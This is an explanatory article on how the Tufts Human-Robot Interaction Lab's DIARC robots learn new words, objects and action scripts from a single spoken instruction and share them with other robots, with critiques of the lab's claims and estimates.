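# How the Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab's robots learn objects and actions from one spoken instruction

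## The problem the lab set itself and the architecture it used

Matthias Scheutz's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University builds robots that people can teach what an object is or how to do something by explaining it once in ordinary speech. The robot can use the explanation immediately and pass it on to other robots. The lab calls this one-shot learning, where "one shot" means a single instruction, which may be several sentences long. The robots run on the lab's DIARC architecture, a set of programs for speech, language, vision, belief and action that operate at the same time.

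Scheutz, Krause and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2017) with the command "Pick up the knife by the handle." The robot has never encountered the word "handle".

An ordinary system can fail on this command at several stages. Its speech recogniser matches sounds against a vocabulary that doesn't include "handle". If a programmer adds the word, the parser, which works out the grammar of the sentence, can't tell which grammar rules apply to it without a part of speech. Even when labelled a noun, the word still has no meaning, and once it is given one, the vision system still has no way of finding the handle in a camera image. A robot that can find the handle must also work out where to close its fingers on an object it may never have seen before. Scheutz and colleagues wanted a robot that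 could get from the unfamiliar sound all the way to the grasp. Earlier systems, by their account, assumed that some of the stages were already solved and learned the others.

They set three requirements for such learning:

- The new knowledge has to join what the robot already knows.
- The robot has to be able to use it immediately in a task.
- The robot has to be able to share it immediately with other robots that run the same architecture.

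The second requirement rules out any method that collects examples and retrains the robot later. The third limits how the robot can store what it learns, because another machine must be able to take in that knowledge without repeating the lesson.

### What counts as teaching

The 2017 paper specifies when an utterance containing an unfamiliar word teaches that word's meaning. It uses three sets of expressions: Wₒ, which name objects, their properties and their parts; Wᵣ, which name relations among parts; and Wᵥ, which name actions, sequences of actions and ways of modifying them. An utterance *U*(*w*, Wₒ, Wᵣ, Wᵥ) defines the concept that *w* names if it meets two conditions. It must mark *w* as the term being defined, as "A table is..." or "I will teach you how to..." does. The rest of the utterance must combine expressions from the three sets so that the meaning of the whole follows from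 the meanings of its parts.

The paper's example defines a medical kit as "a white box with red cross on it and a handle on top". In this sentence, *w* is "medical kit", "white", "red", "box", "cross" and "handle" come from Wₒ, "on" and "on top" come from Wᵣ, and nothing comes from Wᵥ. To learn from the sentence, the robot has to process "medical kit" as a piece of language, work out what the defining phrase means, and tie each part of that phrase to something its own components can use. A vision system with detectors for white, red, boxes, crosses and handles, and a way to check whether one thing is on another, can then look for all of them in the right arrangement. Similarly, "To follow means to stay within one meter of me" gives the robot a new procedure if it already understands everything after "means".

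The robot therefore needs a great deal in place before it can learn this way. The sentence about the medical kit tells it how to combine the kinds of perception it already has, without adding a new one. If the robot lacks "handle", someone must define that too. *Recursive Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning* (2018), a shorter version of the paper, says the robot may have to stop and learn an unknown word within a defining phrase before it can work out the phrase. Each chain of definitions must end in a detector or a primitive action (one the robot can perform without any teaching). Scheutz and colleagues describe the scheme as very general, limited only by the robot's knowledge of language and by what it can perceive and do. That is correct, but those limits largely determine what a real robot can learn.

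One common kind of teaching fits the definition poorly. The sentence "This is a mug", said in front of a mug, contains no descriptive phrase from which to build a meaning. The lab's robots also accept such sentences, but the vision system then has to extract features from the object itself.

"One-shot" has another meaning in machine learning. In image recognition it usually refers to a statistical model that learns to recognise a new visual category from one or a few pictures by drawing on what it learned from other categories. In the Tufts work the single item is an instruction, which may come with no picture. According to the paper, several of the statistical methods, particularly the Bayesian ones, need multiple trials despite their name. That criticism is fair on its own terms, but both approaches depend on earlier preparation. The statistical model needs the categories it learned before,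 and the robot needs detectors that somebody built or trained. The lab's own terms also vary. Its 2018 overview of DIARC uses "zero-shot" for learning a percept or an action from a description without exposure to the thing described, which would cover the medical kit.

### DIARC and ADE

*An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, by Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, presents DIARC as an architecture scheme, meaning a template rather than one fixed program. Each choice of components and connections between them gives a different DIARC instance, which may suit one robot and one kind of task.

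The overview contrasts this with classical cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which developed around a central store of if-then rules. Their modules typically communicate through a shared working memory, and some of these systems run on a fixed cycle of 50 or 100 milliseconds. DIARC has no central cycle. Its components run in parallel, each at a rate that suits its data, and each may keep its own memory and learn in its own way. Researchers often build classical architectures as models of human thought. The lab never intended DIARC as one, although it has used particular instances to model some aspects of cognition.

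A spoken command takes roughly this route through the system. The speech recogniser turns sound into text, and the parser turns the text into a logical expression. The dialogue manager classifies the utterance and selects a reply. The belief component stores facts, draws inferences from them, and typically turns a command into a goal. The action manager (called the Goal Manager in the overview) looks for a stored action that will achieve the goal and runs it, using the vision component to find things and the manipulation component to move the arm. A speech synthesiser voices the replies.

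Each component can represent data internally in whatever form suits its work. For example, vision uses maps of the most conspicuous regions of an image, the parser uses graphs of sentence structure, and the reasoner uses logical clauses. All data passed between components takes the form of logical expressions, which the overview calls a "common currency". The vision component, for instance, advertises what it can detect in the form red(X), mug(X) or on(X,Y). To find a red mug, another component sends a request in those terms, and the vision component assembles a search from the matching detectors. If any part of the request has no matching detector, the search fails.

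This arrangement suits unknown words rather well because a new word can enter an expression as a bare label, and the other components can pass the expression along before any of them has linked the label to anything. According to the overview, every component must cope with incomplete information, because a robot in the open world will not have all the facts at the start.

The components run on ADE, the Agent Development Environment, a software layer similar in function to the widely used Robot Operating System. ADE carries messages between programs that run in parallel, and the lab designed it for security and fault recovery. A developer can add a component by wrapping an existing library in ADE, without rebuilding the rest of the system. ADE also lets two robots share a component and lets components examine one another's states.

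Scheutz and colleagues say in the 2017 paper that their changes would apply equally to other robot architectures, but they demonstrate the changes only in DIARC. An architecture that sends everything through one working memory might need much more rebuilding, and the paper doesn't show how much.

### From 2011 to 2018

Before the 2017 system, the lab worked on learning different kinds of things separately. It began with actions, in *Learning Actions from Human-Robot Dialogues* (Cantrell, Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2011). The 2017 paper cites that work for how a definition, such as the one of "follow", becomes a procedure that the robot can run. It also cites the work as an example of an approach that learns simple behaviours but not complex sequences.

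A robot can make little use of an action unless it knows when the action applies and what it will change. *Tell me when and why to do it!* (Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem with a search-and-rescue example. A robot exploring an unsafe building can enter rooms through open doors but has no action for getting past closed ones. The operator learns that the fire alarm has unlatched all the doors, and tells the robot that if it is at a closed door and pushes the door one metre, it will end up in the room. The system splits the sentence into a precondition (the robot is outside a closed door), an action (push the door one metre) and a result (the robot is in the room). Nobody has said which room, so the system infers it from a stored rule that every door connects a room to a space outside it. The planner, the program that combines actions to reach a goal, can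 then use the new action while the robot is still running. Without the instruction, the robot would search only the rooms with open doors, which are the ones people are most likely to have left already.

Cantrell and colleagues point out that some earlier systems treated a learned sequence as valid only where the robot learned it. A person would have to teach sweeping again in every room.

In 2014, Krause, Zillich, Williams and Scheutz published a method for learning to recognise new objects in one shot through dialogue. The 2017 paper cites it for the idea behind the medical kit example, which is to recognise a new object by its known parts. The 2017 paper also combined object learning with action learning, and changed the speech recogniser and parser so that an instruction could contain a word the robot had never heard. Robert Platt of Northeastern University, who had worked on detecting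 grasps on unfamiliar objects, was a co-author.

They presented it in São Paulo in May 2017 at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. It won the best paper award from among seven nominees across all the conference's tracks (AAMAS, 2017). In *Hot Trends in Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, the programme chairs, Das and Durfee (2018), praised its careful integration of many systems, from low-level perception to high-level generalisation.

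The 2018 version appeared at IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, in a track for the best papers of sister conferences. In its new demonstration, a robot learns to pass a plate. Partway through the lesson, the robot encounters "pick up", another action it does not know, and learns it before continuing.

### Was it the first?

Scheutz and colleagues describe the 2017 work as the first demonstration of one-shot learning of objects and actions from spoken instruction in a cognitive robotic architecture. Their discussion goes further, claiming that to their knowledge no robot had previously learned action sequences, or how to handle unknown parts of objects, solely from natural language. The two halves of this claim do not hold up equally well.

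The idea of teaching a machine a procedure once, in words, was more than twenty years old. In 1995, Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* described a system called Instructo-Soar. In their sample dialogue, an instructor tells it to push the green button and it asks how. One of the steps is to move above the button. The system has no procedure for that either, so it asks again, learns the smaller step and returns to the larger one. The plate demonstration follows the same pattern. Huffman and Laird needed to teach a new procedure only once, and they wanted the system to learn more than the steps. If the instructor has it hold a door open with a red block, it should learn that the object must be heavy enough and that its colour does not matter. Instructo-Soar used prior knowledge to explain why each instruction worked, and generalised from the explanation.

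Huffman and Laird say that turning sentences into Instructo-Soar's internal form was not their focus, that they used fairly standard techniques for it, and that the system did not meet their own general requirement on this point.

The broad claim also fails for spoken instruction. In *Using Dialog and Human Observations to Dictate Tasks to a Learning Robot Assistant*, Rybski, Stolarz and colleagues (2008) had already taught a robot a series of steps aloud, using dialogue to fill in whatever the person left out. But their robot followed the person around to gather information about when each action applied, and its vocabulary was fixed, so it neither learned "solely from natural language" nor met the requirement to cope with new words.

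The closest rival to the Tufts system is Rosie, a robot agent built on Soar. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025, first published in 2012), Mohan, Mininger and colleagues describe Rosie using a table-top arm and learning the meanings of words, including what they refer to in the world and what to do in response to them. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, report that Rosie starts a new exchange with the instructor whenever it encounters a new word, and that it can learn nouns, adjectives, prepositions and verbs. Its designers supply the primitive actions, the fact that objects have a colour, a size and a shape, and some basic spatial relations. The Tufts robots start with much the same kind of built-in actions and knowledge.

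*Interactively Learning Strategies for Handling References to Unseen or Unknown Objects* (Mininger and Laird, 2016) describes the mobile version, in which the instructor types into a chat window, so the robot never has to pick a new word out of speech. The robot recognises objects by printed markers, and a person lifts them on and off it. The Tufts robots, by contrast, had to handle the sound of the new word and, in the knife demonstration, recognise and grasp an unmarked part of a real object. No earlier system in this group does everything from hearing a new word to grasping the object, so the claim to be first looks sound for that full process.

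Rosie does go further in one respect, because an instructor can teach it to recognise an unfamiliar colour, such as red, by showing it examples. The 2017 paper's grammar of usable instructions includes "red" in a fixed list of words for colour, shape, size and texture.

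## How a robot learns a new word and the object it names

The knife demonstration begins with the command "Pick up the knife by the handle." The robot can already recognise a knife and pick things up, but it doesn't know the word "handle". After a short conversation about the word, it picks up the knife by the handle. During this process, each of the robot's components stores its own information about the word under the label UT1, short for "unknown token 1".

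### From a new sound to a command

Standard speech recognisers can usually detect that a word is outside their vocabulary, but they can't add it immediately. Scheutz and colleagues therefore built a one-shot recogniser, which can run alone or beside a conventional one. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores examples of words and identifies a sound by finding the most similar example. If no example is similar enough, the recogniser treats the sound as a new word and stores its acoustic features and the original recording under a new label. The label then replaces the word in the text sent to the parser, as in "Pick up the knife by the UT1."

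Adding a word takes the same short time, written O(1), however many words the recogniser already holds, because it only stores one more example and needs no retraining. Recognising a word takes work proportional to the number of stored examples *n*, written O(*n*), because the recogniser has to compare each incoming sound with all of them. The comparisons are independent, so a computer can run many of them at once. Scheutz and colleagues accept that the method is less accurate than more sophisticated recognisers.

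The robot must also recognise "handle" in a different sentence. The lab adapted an existing algorithm for this, Acoustic DP-Ngrams, which lines up two sequences of sound features and finds the stretches that match. Researchers had previously used it to find units smaller than words. The lab weighted it towards longer matches so that it would pick out whole words, and smoothed the features so that small differences in pronunciation would matter less.

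The parser then has to fit UT1 into the grammar of the sentence. Its dictionary gives each known word a grammatical type and a meaning:

| Word | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pickup | `C/NP[PP]` | `λx. pickup(?ACTOR, x)` |
| the | `NP/N` | `λx. x` |
| knife | `N` | `knife` |
| by | `(NP[PP]/NP)\NP` | `λx λy. partOf(y, x)` |

N is a noun, NP a noun phrase, NP[PP] a noun phrase that includes a prepositional phrase, and C a complete command. A forward slash means the word needs something on its right, and a backslash means it needs something on its left. "The" needs a noun on its right. "By" needs a noun phrase on each side, and its meaning is a function that makes the one on the right (y) a part of the one on the left (x). The paper treats "pick up" as a single word to keep the example simple.

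The parser works through the sentence one word at a time. By the time it reaches UT1, "by" has taken "the knife" on its left and still needs a noun phrase on its right. The second "the" has started that phrase but has no noun yet. The parser fills the gap by giving UT1 the type N. A noun of this kind takes no arguments, so its meaning is simply its label. The whole sentence now combines into pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife)), where "self" is the robot. (The paper prints the arguments of partOf in both orders; its account of the demonstration puts the part first.)

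If the words before an unknown word need nothing more, the parser waits briefly to see whether the next word needs something before it. If no word comes, the parser assumes that the unknown word completes the sentence, as "waves" does in "the robot waves".

These are guesses from the neighbouring words, and some will be wrong. The rule, as the paper describes it, would also treat "serrated" as a noun in "the serrated knife", because "the" takes a noun there too. According to the lab's overview of DIARC, the parser updates a new word's type when the robot hears the word again. The 2017 paper lists better inference of types among the improvements still to make.

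### The failed search and the question

The dialogue manager treats the expression as a literal command, and the robot replies "OK". The belief component produces the goal pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife), leftArm) and sends it to the action manager. To pick something up, the robot needs a place to put its fingers, so the action manager has the vision component search for on(graspPoint, partOf(UT1, knife)).

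The vision component builds a search for each request out of smaller modules:

- Detectors divide the scene into candidate objects, or an object into its parts. Some are general, such as one that separates the things standing on a table, and others look for one kind of thing, such as faces.
- Validators check candidates that a detector has already separated out, for a property such as shape or for a relation such as "part of".
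- Trackers follow an object from one camera frame to the next once it has passed every check, and make it available to the rest of the system.

No module matches UT1, so the search fails, which makes the pick-up action fail too. The action manager reports the failure to the dialogue manager, and the robot asks "But what is a handle?" The speech recogniser had registered the word as new much earlier, but in this design the failed action triggers the question. This is why the robot agrees to the instruction before asking about a word in it.

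The robot can't pronounce the word it is asking about. Its speech synthesiser works from text, and the only text it has is "UT1", which would mean nothing to the person. The lab had the robot play back the stored recording instead, so it asks its question with "handle" in the speaker's own voice. Scheutz and colleagues call this "parroting" and admit that it sounds funny. The robot also can't change the ending or stress of a recorded word. It could instead ask the person to spell the word, and then say it in its own voice.

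The person answers, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." The speech recogniser matches the last word to UT1, and the parser produces is(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)). Because the sentence describes something visible, the dialogue manager's rules change this to looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)), which the belief component stores. The vision component has a standing request for every fact of the form looksLike(X, Y), so it receives this one immediately. From then on, it treats a search for UT1 as a search for the orange part of a knife.

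When the person repeats the command, the action manager sends the same request, and the vision component now has a module for every term in it. The vision component first finds the knife, then looks for orange only within the knife, not across the whole scene. The result is a scene graph, a network whose nodes represent objects and parts and whose links represent the relations between them. Each label has a confidence between 0 and 1.

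### Choosing where to grasp

Once the robot knows which part is the handle, it still has to work out how to hold it. The lab used grasp detection, which looks for suitable hand positions directly in the cloud of points that a depth camera records. Traditional systems plan grasps on a three-dimensional model of the object and then estimate how the real object is lying, so they don't work for an object without a model.

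The 2017 paper takes its grasping method from Gualtieri, ten Pas and colleagues' *High precision grasp pose detection in dense clutter* (2016). Their program generates several thousand candidate hand poses (positions and orientations). For each candidate, it moves a simulated hand towards the object until the fingers touch the point cloud, and drops the candidate if no part of the cloud lies between the fingers. A four-layer neural network then classifies each remaining candidate as a grasp or not, using images of the surface between the fingers and of the space hidden from the cameras.

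The program labelled the network's training examples itself, using the geometry of known objects. It labelled a grasp as good if the surfaces under the two fingers faced in exactly opposite directions along the line between them, so that even a little friction would hold the object. When a real robot used the method to clear jumbled objects from a tray, it succeeded in 268 of 288 attempts, or about 93%.

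The robot can be strict about which grasps it accepts, because an object can usually be grasped in hundreds of ways. For one shampoo bottle, a threshold at which 99% of the accepted grasps were good kept only 27% of all the good ones, which still left plenty to choose from.

The network rates grasps by shape alone, so it may well rate one on the blade as highly as one on the handle. The request on(graspPoint, partOf(UT1, knife)) limits the grasp to the handle. The manipulation component chooses a grasp that satisfies this request, moves the arm there and lifts. The 93% figure is for grasping an object anywhere, and holding it by one named part is harder.

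In the demonstration, the person decides which part of the object the robot should hold. The DIARC overview also describes a component that can choose the part based on the situation. Its rules could make the robot take a knife by the handle to use it, but by the blade to hand it to someone.

Newer systems restrict the choice of grasp in much the same way. *FineGrasp* (2025) uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together, to mark the named part in the image, then discards every grasp outside the marked area. Because such models often locate parts poorly, the system first finds the whole object, crops the image to it and then looks for the part.

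*OVAL-Grasp* (2025) lets a robot find the right part of an object without being taught the part's name. A language model works out from the task which part the robot should hold or avoid, and a vision-language model finds that part. In tests with 20 household objects and three tasks for each, it picked out the correct part 95% of the time, and the robot grasped the correct area 78.3% of the time. A robot therefore no longer needs anyone to explain the word for a part as common as a handle, but instruction still matters for things that were not in the models' training data.

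### Pointing and defining

The sentence about the orange part defines "handle" using concepts the robot already has. A definition like this doesn't require the object to be present. When a person instead shows the robot an object and says "this object is a knife", the vision component has to build a model from visual data. According to Scheutz and colleagues, the lab's methods for this had so far relied on the overall shape of the object's point cloud.

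Definition is the route that Krause, Zillich and colleagues, in *Learning to Recognize Novel Objects in One Shot through Human-Robot Interactions*, tested in 2014. They put a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, in front of a table with several objects it did not know. A person asked whether it could see a medkit. The vision component had no such type of object, so the robot asked what one looked like. The person said, "It is a white box with a red cross on it", which the language system translated into:

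color(X, white) ∧ type(X, box) ∧ color(Y, red) ∧ type(Y, cross) ∧ on(Y, X)

The vision component split the description into a search for white boxes, a search for red crosses, and a check for a cross on a box. "Red cross" could have meant a solid object or a printed mark, but the robot had a validator only for printed crosses, so the ambiguity never caused trouble. The robot found the medkit among the other objects, then found it again and pointed to it after someone had moved and turned it.

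The robot also learned two other objects, a yellow box marked with a radioactivity sign and an orange cylinder marked with a biohazard sign, from one description each. Neither description gave a colour for the symbol, so a symbol of any colour would match, whereas the medkit's symbol had to be red.

Krause and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and give no success rates. Three objects are too few to show how often the method would work, especially since the robot had the right detectors for each. They also point out that many natural things, such as plants and rock formations, don't divide neatly into parts that people have words for. For those, they suggest training on many examples and then using the result to describe other things, so that a "flower bed" could be several flowers in a row.

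Some manufactured objects are hard to describe too. RAI Institute's *Show, Don't Tell* reports that even very large models struggle with objects unlike their training data, and that a person may spend minutes or even hours looking for a description that works. The institute is arguing for its own method, in which a person demonstrates the object to the robot, but any system that learns from definitions faces this difficulty.

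### Not all handles are orange

Scheutz and colleagues say that one exposure can't teach the vision system a general concept. A robot that sees one mug can't tell that the shape matters and the colour doesn't. It would need to see more mugs or hear more about them. They apply the same limit to definitions. "The orange part of the knife is the handle" is true of the knife on the table, but most other handles aren't orange.

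This seems right for the handle but too strict for definitions in general. The medkit sentence roughly describes what makes something a medkit, and it would fit a second medkit just as well. The handle sentence only picks out a part of the object in front of the speaker. Krause and colleagues had deliberately excluded such descriptions from their study. Their example was "the cup on the left", in which "on the left" helps the listener find the cup but doesn't describe what makes it a cup.

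The stored expression, looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)), doesn't record this difference, because nothing in it refers to one particular knife. If the robot applied it literally, it would fail to find a black handle, and it would move its fingers to the blade of any knife whose blade was orange. A person could correct the robot only after noticing the mistake.

### Learning from many situations

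The 2017 paper suggests that quick lessons could at least supply labelled examples from which a robot might later learn a general concept. The lab then added a slower kind of learning alongside instruction, described in *Acquisition of Word-Object Associations from Human-Robot and Human-Human Dialogues* (Sadeghi, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2019). The researchers were mainly concerned with the teacher's time, since a person who has to introduce every object separately will need many hours to teach a large vocabulary.

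The slower method, cross-situational learning, compares the words the robot hears with the objects it sees at the time. If "mug" keeps coming up when a mug is in view and other objects come and go, the mug is probably what the word refers to. The program looks for the lexicon *L*, a set of links between words and objects, that best explains the situations *C* it has met:

P(*L* | *C*) ∝ P(*C* | *L*) P(*L*), with P(*L*) ∝ e^(−α|*L*|)

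P(*C* | *L*) measures how well the links explain what people said in each scene, allowing for the different objects they might have been talking about. P(*L*) falls as the number of links |*L*| rises, at a rate set by α. This favours one word for each object, so the robot tends to link a new word to an object that has no name yet.

Direct instruction makes it easier to match a new word to its object. The program removes words and objects that a person has already taught from each situation, and uses the parser to remove words known not to be nouns. In the first demonstration, a person taught the robot the word "plate", put a bottle beside the plate and said "point to the bottle". That left one unknown noun and one unnamed object, and the robot pointed to the bottle.

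In the second demonstration, the robot again learned "plate" by instruction, then heard two people say five sentences, such as "I put the mug next to the plate," as they moved things around. Afterwards it pointed correctly to the plate, the box and the mug but got the bottle wrong. Sadeghi and colleagues say that hearing "bottle" in a larger and more varied set of situations could correct the error.

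They also ran simulations of 100 situations each, adding objects that nobody mentioned. Without these distractors, the score for learning the right links approached its maximum of 1. Drawing the distractors from a larger pool of objects made learning slower and less accurate. But when the pool stayed the same size, putting more distractors in each scene improved the results. They attribute this to each distractor appearing more often and becoming familiar.

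Krenn, Sadeghi and colleagues (2020) also tested the same kind of learner in *Models of Cross-Situational and Crossmodal Word Learning in Task-Oriented Scenarios*, and it coped well with mistakes in speech and object recognition. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of learned links between words and objects that are correct with the share of correct links that were learned. The learner's mean score at the worst noise level was 0.76. The lowest scores for three simpler methods, based on counting how often words and objects occurred together, were 0.2, 0.28 and 0.55.

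None of this solves the problem of the orange handle. The 2019 system learns only which word goes with which object, not which features make something a handle, and it assumes that the vision component can already detect and track every object involved. It also treats whatever a person teaches it directly as ground truth, which the slower learner can't change, so further experience would not correct a lesson that was too narrow. Sadeghi and colleagues propose that the robot could ask questions before giving the same protection to a link it has learned on its own.

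In a more recent paper from the lab, *Instruction-Based Self-Supervised Online Training of the Perceptual Subsystem*, Schneider, Krause and colleagues (2025) use instruction to start new training of the robot's vision system while it is running. The training data are synthetic, and a mapping between language and geometry connects the words to prototypes of the objects. They report that this training increased the range of things the robot could recognise, and that its representations of objects kept a structure people could interpret.

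## How a robot learns a procedure and passes it to another robot

The robot needs a procedure to understand a word for an action, just as it needed a way to find a handle to understand "handle". The action manager builds this procedure from the steps a person dictates. Scheutz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a robot that didn't know how to squat.

### Recording a squat

The lesson begins when the person says "I will teach you how to do a squat." The dialogue manager recognises this as the start of a lesson, and the action manager starts recording. The person then gives four commands that the robot already understands, and the robot answers "OK" to each. "That is how you do a squat" ends the recording, and the action manager stores a script with a title line and one line for each command:

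| What the person says | Line of the script |
|---|---|
| "I will teach you how to do a squat" | `script UT0(actor:a);` |
| "Raise your hands" | `raise-hand(a,all);` |
| "Crouch" | `crouch(a);` |
| "Stand up" | `stand-up(a);` |
| "Lower your hands" | `lower-hand(a,all);` |

UT0 is the label for "squat", and *a* is whoever performs the action. The script has "all" in two places because the person said the plural "hands". When the person says "Do a squat", the action manager finds the script under its label and runs the four steps in order. The 2017 paper reports a success rate of nearly 100% for repeated commands but doesn't give the number of attempts. That figure mainly reflects how reliable the four existing movements are, since the robot learns nothing more by repeating them.

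The top line of the script lists what the action needs to run, which the action manager infers from the opening sentence. "Do a squat" involves only the robot, so the script has one argument, the actor. "I will teach you how to empty the box" adds an object, which gives empty(actor:a, object:y). The word after the verb can also modify the verb, as in "stand up", or name another agent, as in "greet John", so the action manager relies on the language components to mark the difference. Because *y* is a variable, the robot can use the script on another box without a new lesson.

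The action manager also records what each step changes, such as the new position of the arms after "raise your hands". It files the finished script under its name, starting conditions and results, so the robot can look for an action that achieves a particular goal. This is of little use for a squat, which leaves the robot standing much as it was before, but it is more useful for emptying a box. If the steps don't make the purpose clear, a person can state it separately.

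### A lesson within a lesson

The robot already knew every step of the squat. In *Recursive Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning*, the 2018 version of the work, a person tells the robot to pass a plate just after it has learned what a plate is. "Pass" is a new word, so the command becomes the goal UT1(self, ι(x).plate(x)), where ι(x) works like "the" and picks out the plate in front of the robot. The action manager has no script for UT1, so the robot says it doesn't know how to do that.

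The person starts teaching the robot to pass the plate, and the first step is "Pick up the plate." The robot doesn't know how to do that either, so the person begins another lesson inside the first, with three steps: find the plate, grab it and move it up. When the person says, "That is how you pick up the plate," the robot returns to the unfinished lesson on passing. The person then adds the last two steps, moving the plate forward and releasing it.

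The paper prints the dialogue but not the scripts. Reconstructed in the notation of the squat, with English names in place of the labels, they would look roughly like this:

```
script pick-up(actor:a, object:y);
  find(a,y);
  grab(a,y);
  move(a,y,up);

script pass(actor:a, object:y);
  pick-up(a,y);
  move(a,y,forward);
  release(a,y);
```

The script for passing a plate refers to the script for picking it up instead of repeating its steps, so the robot can also pick up a plate without passing it, or use the pick-up script in a later lesson. Scripts can be nested more deeply. At the lowest level, the vision component supplies the primitive action for finding an object, and the manipulation component supplies those for grasping and moving it. According to the lab's overview of DIARC, scripts can also contain comparisons, arithmetic, conditions and loops. The 2018 system listens for words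 such as "if" and "while" to identify conditions and loops, though neither the squat lesson nor the plate lesson uses them.

Few people would think to say "find the plate" when explaining how to pick one up, but unless the robot is told to, it won't look for a plate when it runs the script. The 2018 paper suggests that the system could work out the missing step after failing to pick something up. Without that improvement, the teacher needs to know something about how the robot works, which makes the lesson a little more like programming.

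The lesson also doesn't include waiting until someone has taken the plate. At the end, the robot just holds it out and lets go. Scheutz and colleagues call this a simplified version of passing and say a fuller one would include the recipient.

### Actions that involve several agents

In the same year, *One-Shot Interaction Learning from Natural Language Instruction and Demonstration* (Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2018) presented a framework that lets a robot learn actions involving several agents. According to the DIARC overview, each step in the script for such an action names the agent that should perform it. The system carries out the step if that agent is a DIARC robot, but if it is a person or some other machine, the robot watches for the result.

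A script can include an observer, a special primitive action that checks whether a condition such as touching(X,Y) is true. The script pauses until the observer succeeds or runs out of time. A better script for passing a plate could use an observer to make the robot hold the plate until the recipient's hand touches it. But someone can touch a plate without holding it, so a safe handover would need an observer that can recognise a firm grip.

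### From Cindy to Aandy

The lab demonstrated the transfer of a learned action three years before it published its work on the squat. In *Teach One, Teach All* (2014), Scheutz describes two robots, Cindy and Aandy, that know what a medical kit is but don't know how to pick one up, or how to pick up anything else by a handle. When a person asks Aandy and then Cindy to pick up the kit, both say they don't know how.

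The person teaches Cindy through speech and physical demonstration. "Put your hand above the medkit with your palm up like this," the person says, showing the position, and then tells Cindy to close its hand and lift the kit. Cindy turns the lesson into a script. When the person asks Cindy to tell Aandy how to pick up the kit, Cindy sends the script and reports that the transfer is complete. Aandy can then pick up the kit, which it couldn't do a moment earlier.

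Unlike the squat, which the robot learned from words alone, this lesson depends on the demonstration, because the words "like this" mean little without it. Cindy has to work out which aspects of the person's hand position matter, so that the script will still work if the kit is moved or turned. According to Scheutz, the script needs to capture where the hand should end up relative to the handle, without depending on the exact position of either.

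The 2017 and 2018 papers cite the 2014 work on how robots can share what they learn, but don't demonstrate another transfer. In Tufts University's *The Human-Robot Connection*, trustee Steven Karol recalls seeing one of the lab's robots learn simple tasks by voice and instantly "train" a second robot to do them. He and his wife later funded Scheutz's professorship.

### What the receiving robot needs

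A script is easy to transmit, but another robot can use it only if the two systems have enough in common. ADE gives each robot a registry, a directory of its components and the services they offer. When registries are linked, components on one robot can find those on another. The robots must also agree on data types, so that both interpret a script, a map or a word's entry the same way. Scheutz adds that robots need a formal way to describe the hardware and software each item of knowledge requires.

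The receiving robot must be able to perform every action in the script. A robot that received only the script for passing a plate would fail at the first step if it couldn't pick up a plate. In the Trustees of Tufts College's patent, *Systems and methods enabling online one-shot learning and generalization by intelligent systems*, the first robot therefore also sends any other scripts that the second one needs and doesn't have.

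Two robots can run the same script but perform its primitive actions differently. Each has its own software for controlling its body, so they might move their joints quite differently in response to crouch(a). Demonstrated movements are harder to share. The patent describes recording every position of a moving hand, which works for a gesture such as "stop" because the robot can replay it. For a robot with a very different arm, it may be better to store only the final position and let the robot plan its own path there.

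Some differences between robots' bodies are too large for this to help. Scheutz and colleagues point out that the PR2 can learn how to squat but can't do it, because it has no legs. The Nao, a small humanoid robot, might not grip well enough to pick up a knife by its handle.

When a robot learns to squat, it adds a new script and leaves its other scripts unchanged, so it can send another robot a copy of the new script alone. This makes transfer easier than with a neural network, where training on something new can alter what the network learned before, and usually no separate part of the network contains only the new lesson.

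But even when a transfer leaves the receiver's old knowledge unchanged, the new item may contradict it. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. Suppose Aandy had previously learned to pick up medical kits by their sides. After the transfer, it would have two procedures for the same command and would need a way to choose between them. The original learner can also have this problem if people give it conflicting instructions.

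Two robots may also use the same label for different new words. The speech recogniser numbers new words in the order it hears them, so UT1 means "handle" in the 2017 demonstration and "pass" in the 2018 one. If robots with these two histories exchanged knowledge, they would have to change some labels to avoid mixing up the words. They would also have to exchange the stored sounds, or the receiver wouldn't recognise the spoken command. According to the papers, robots can transmit everything associated with a new word, but the papers include no explanation of how the robots would reconcile their labels.

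### The thousandfold estimate

Scheutz wanted robots to send scripts directly to one another and also to store what they learned online, where it would remain available if a robot broke and new robots could download it. RoboEarth, an EU-funded project, was already building a shared repository for robots. But Scheutz claimed that nobody else had shown several robots sharing knowledge that one of them had learned in one shot during a task.

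He illustrated the potential with an example in which 10% of the world's 20 million service robots were connected, each robot received one lesson a day, and the lessons covered 1,000 different things in total. Sharing would give each robot access to all 1,000, instead of the one thing a day it would learn alone.

That result follows from the assumptions, but the paper also says that they imply a "95% overhead" from people teaching the same things repeatedly. The correct figure is much higher:

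2,000,000 lessons ÷ 1,000 different items = 2,000 lessons per item

Only one of those 2,000 lessons is necessary, so the other 1,999, or 99.95%, are duplicates. If the overhead really were 95%, there would be 100,000 different items a day and the gain would be 100,000-fold.

The gain depends on how many different things people teach. Scheutz assumes that they will teach 1,000 new things every day, although many lessons would probably repeat earlier ones. He also counts every item as a gain for every robot, but a robot without arms would get no practical benefit from learning to pick up a medical kit.

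### Sharing a component

When Cindy sends Aandy a script, each robot ends up with its own copy. DIARC also lets two robots share a component while both are running, so nothing has to be copied. The DIARC overview demonstrates this with two Nao robots, Dempster and Shafer. They share the components for speech recognition, language, dialogue, belief and goal management, but each has its own component for moving and speaking.

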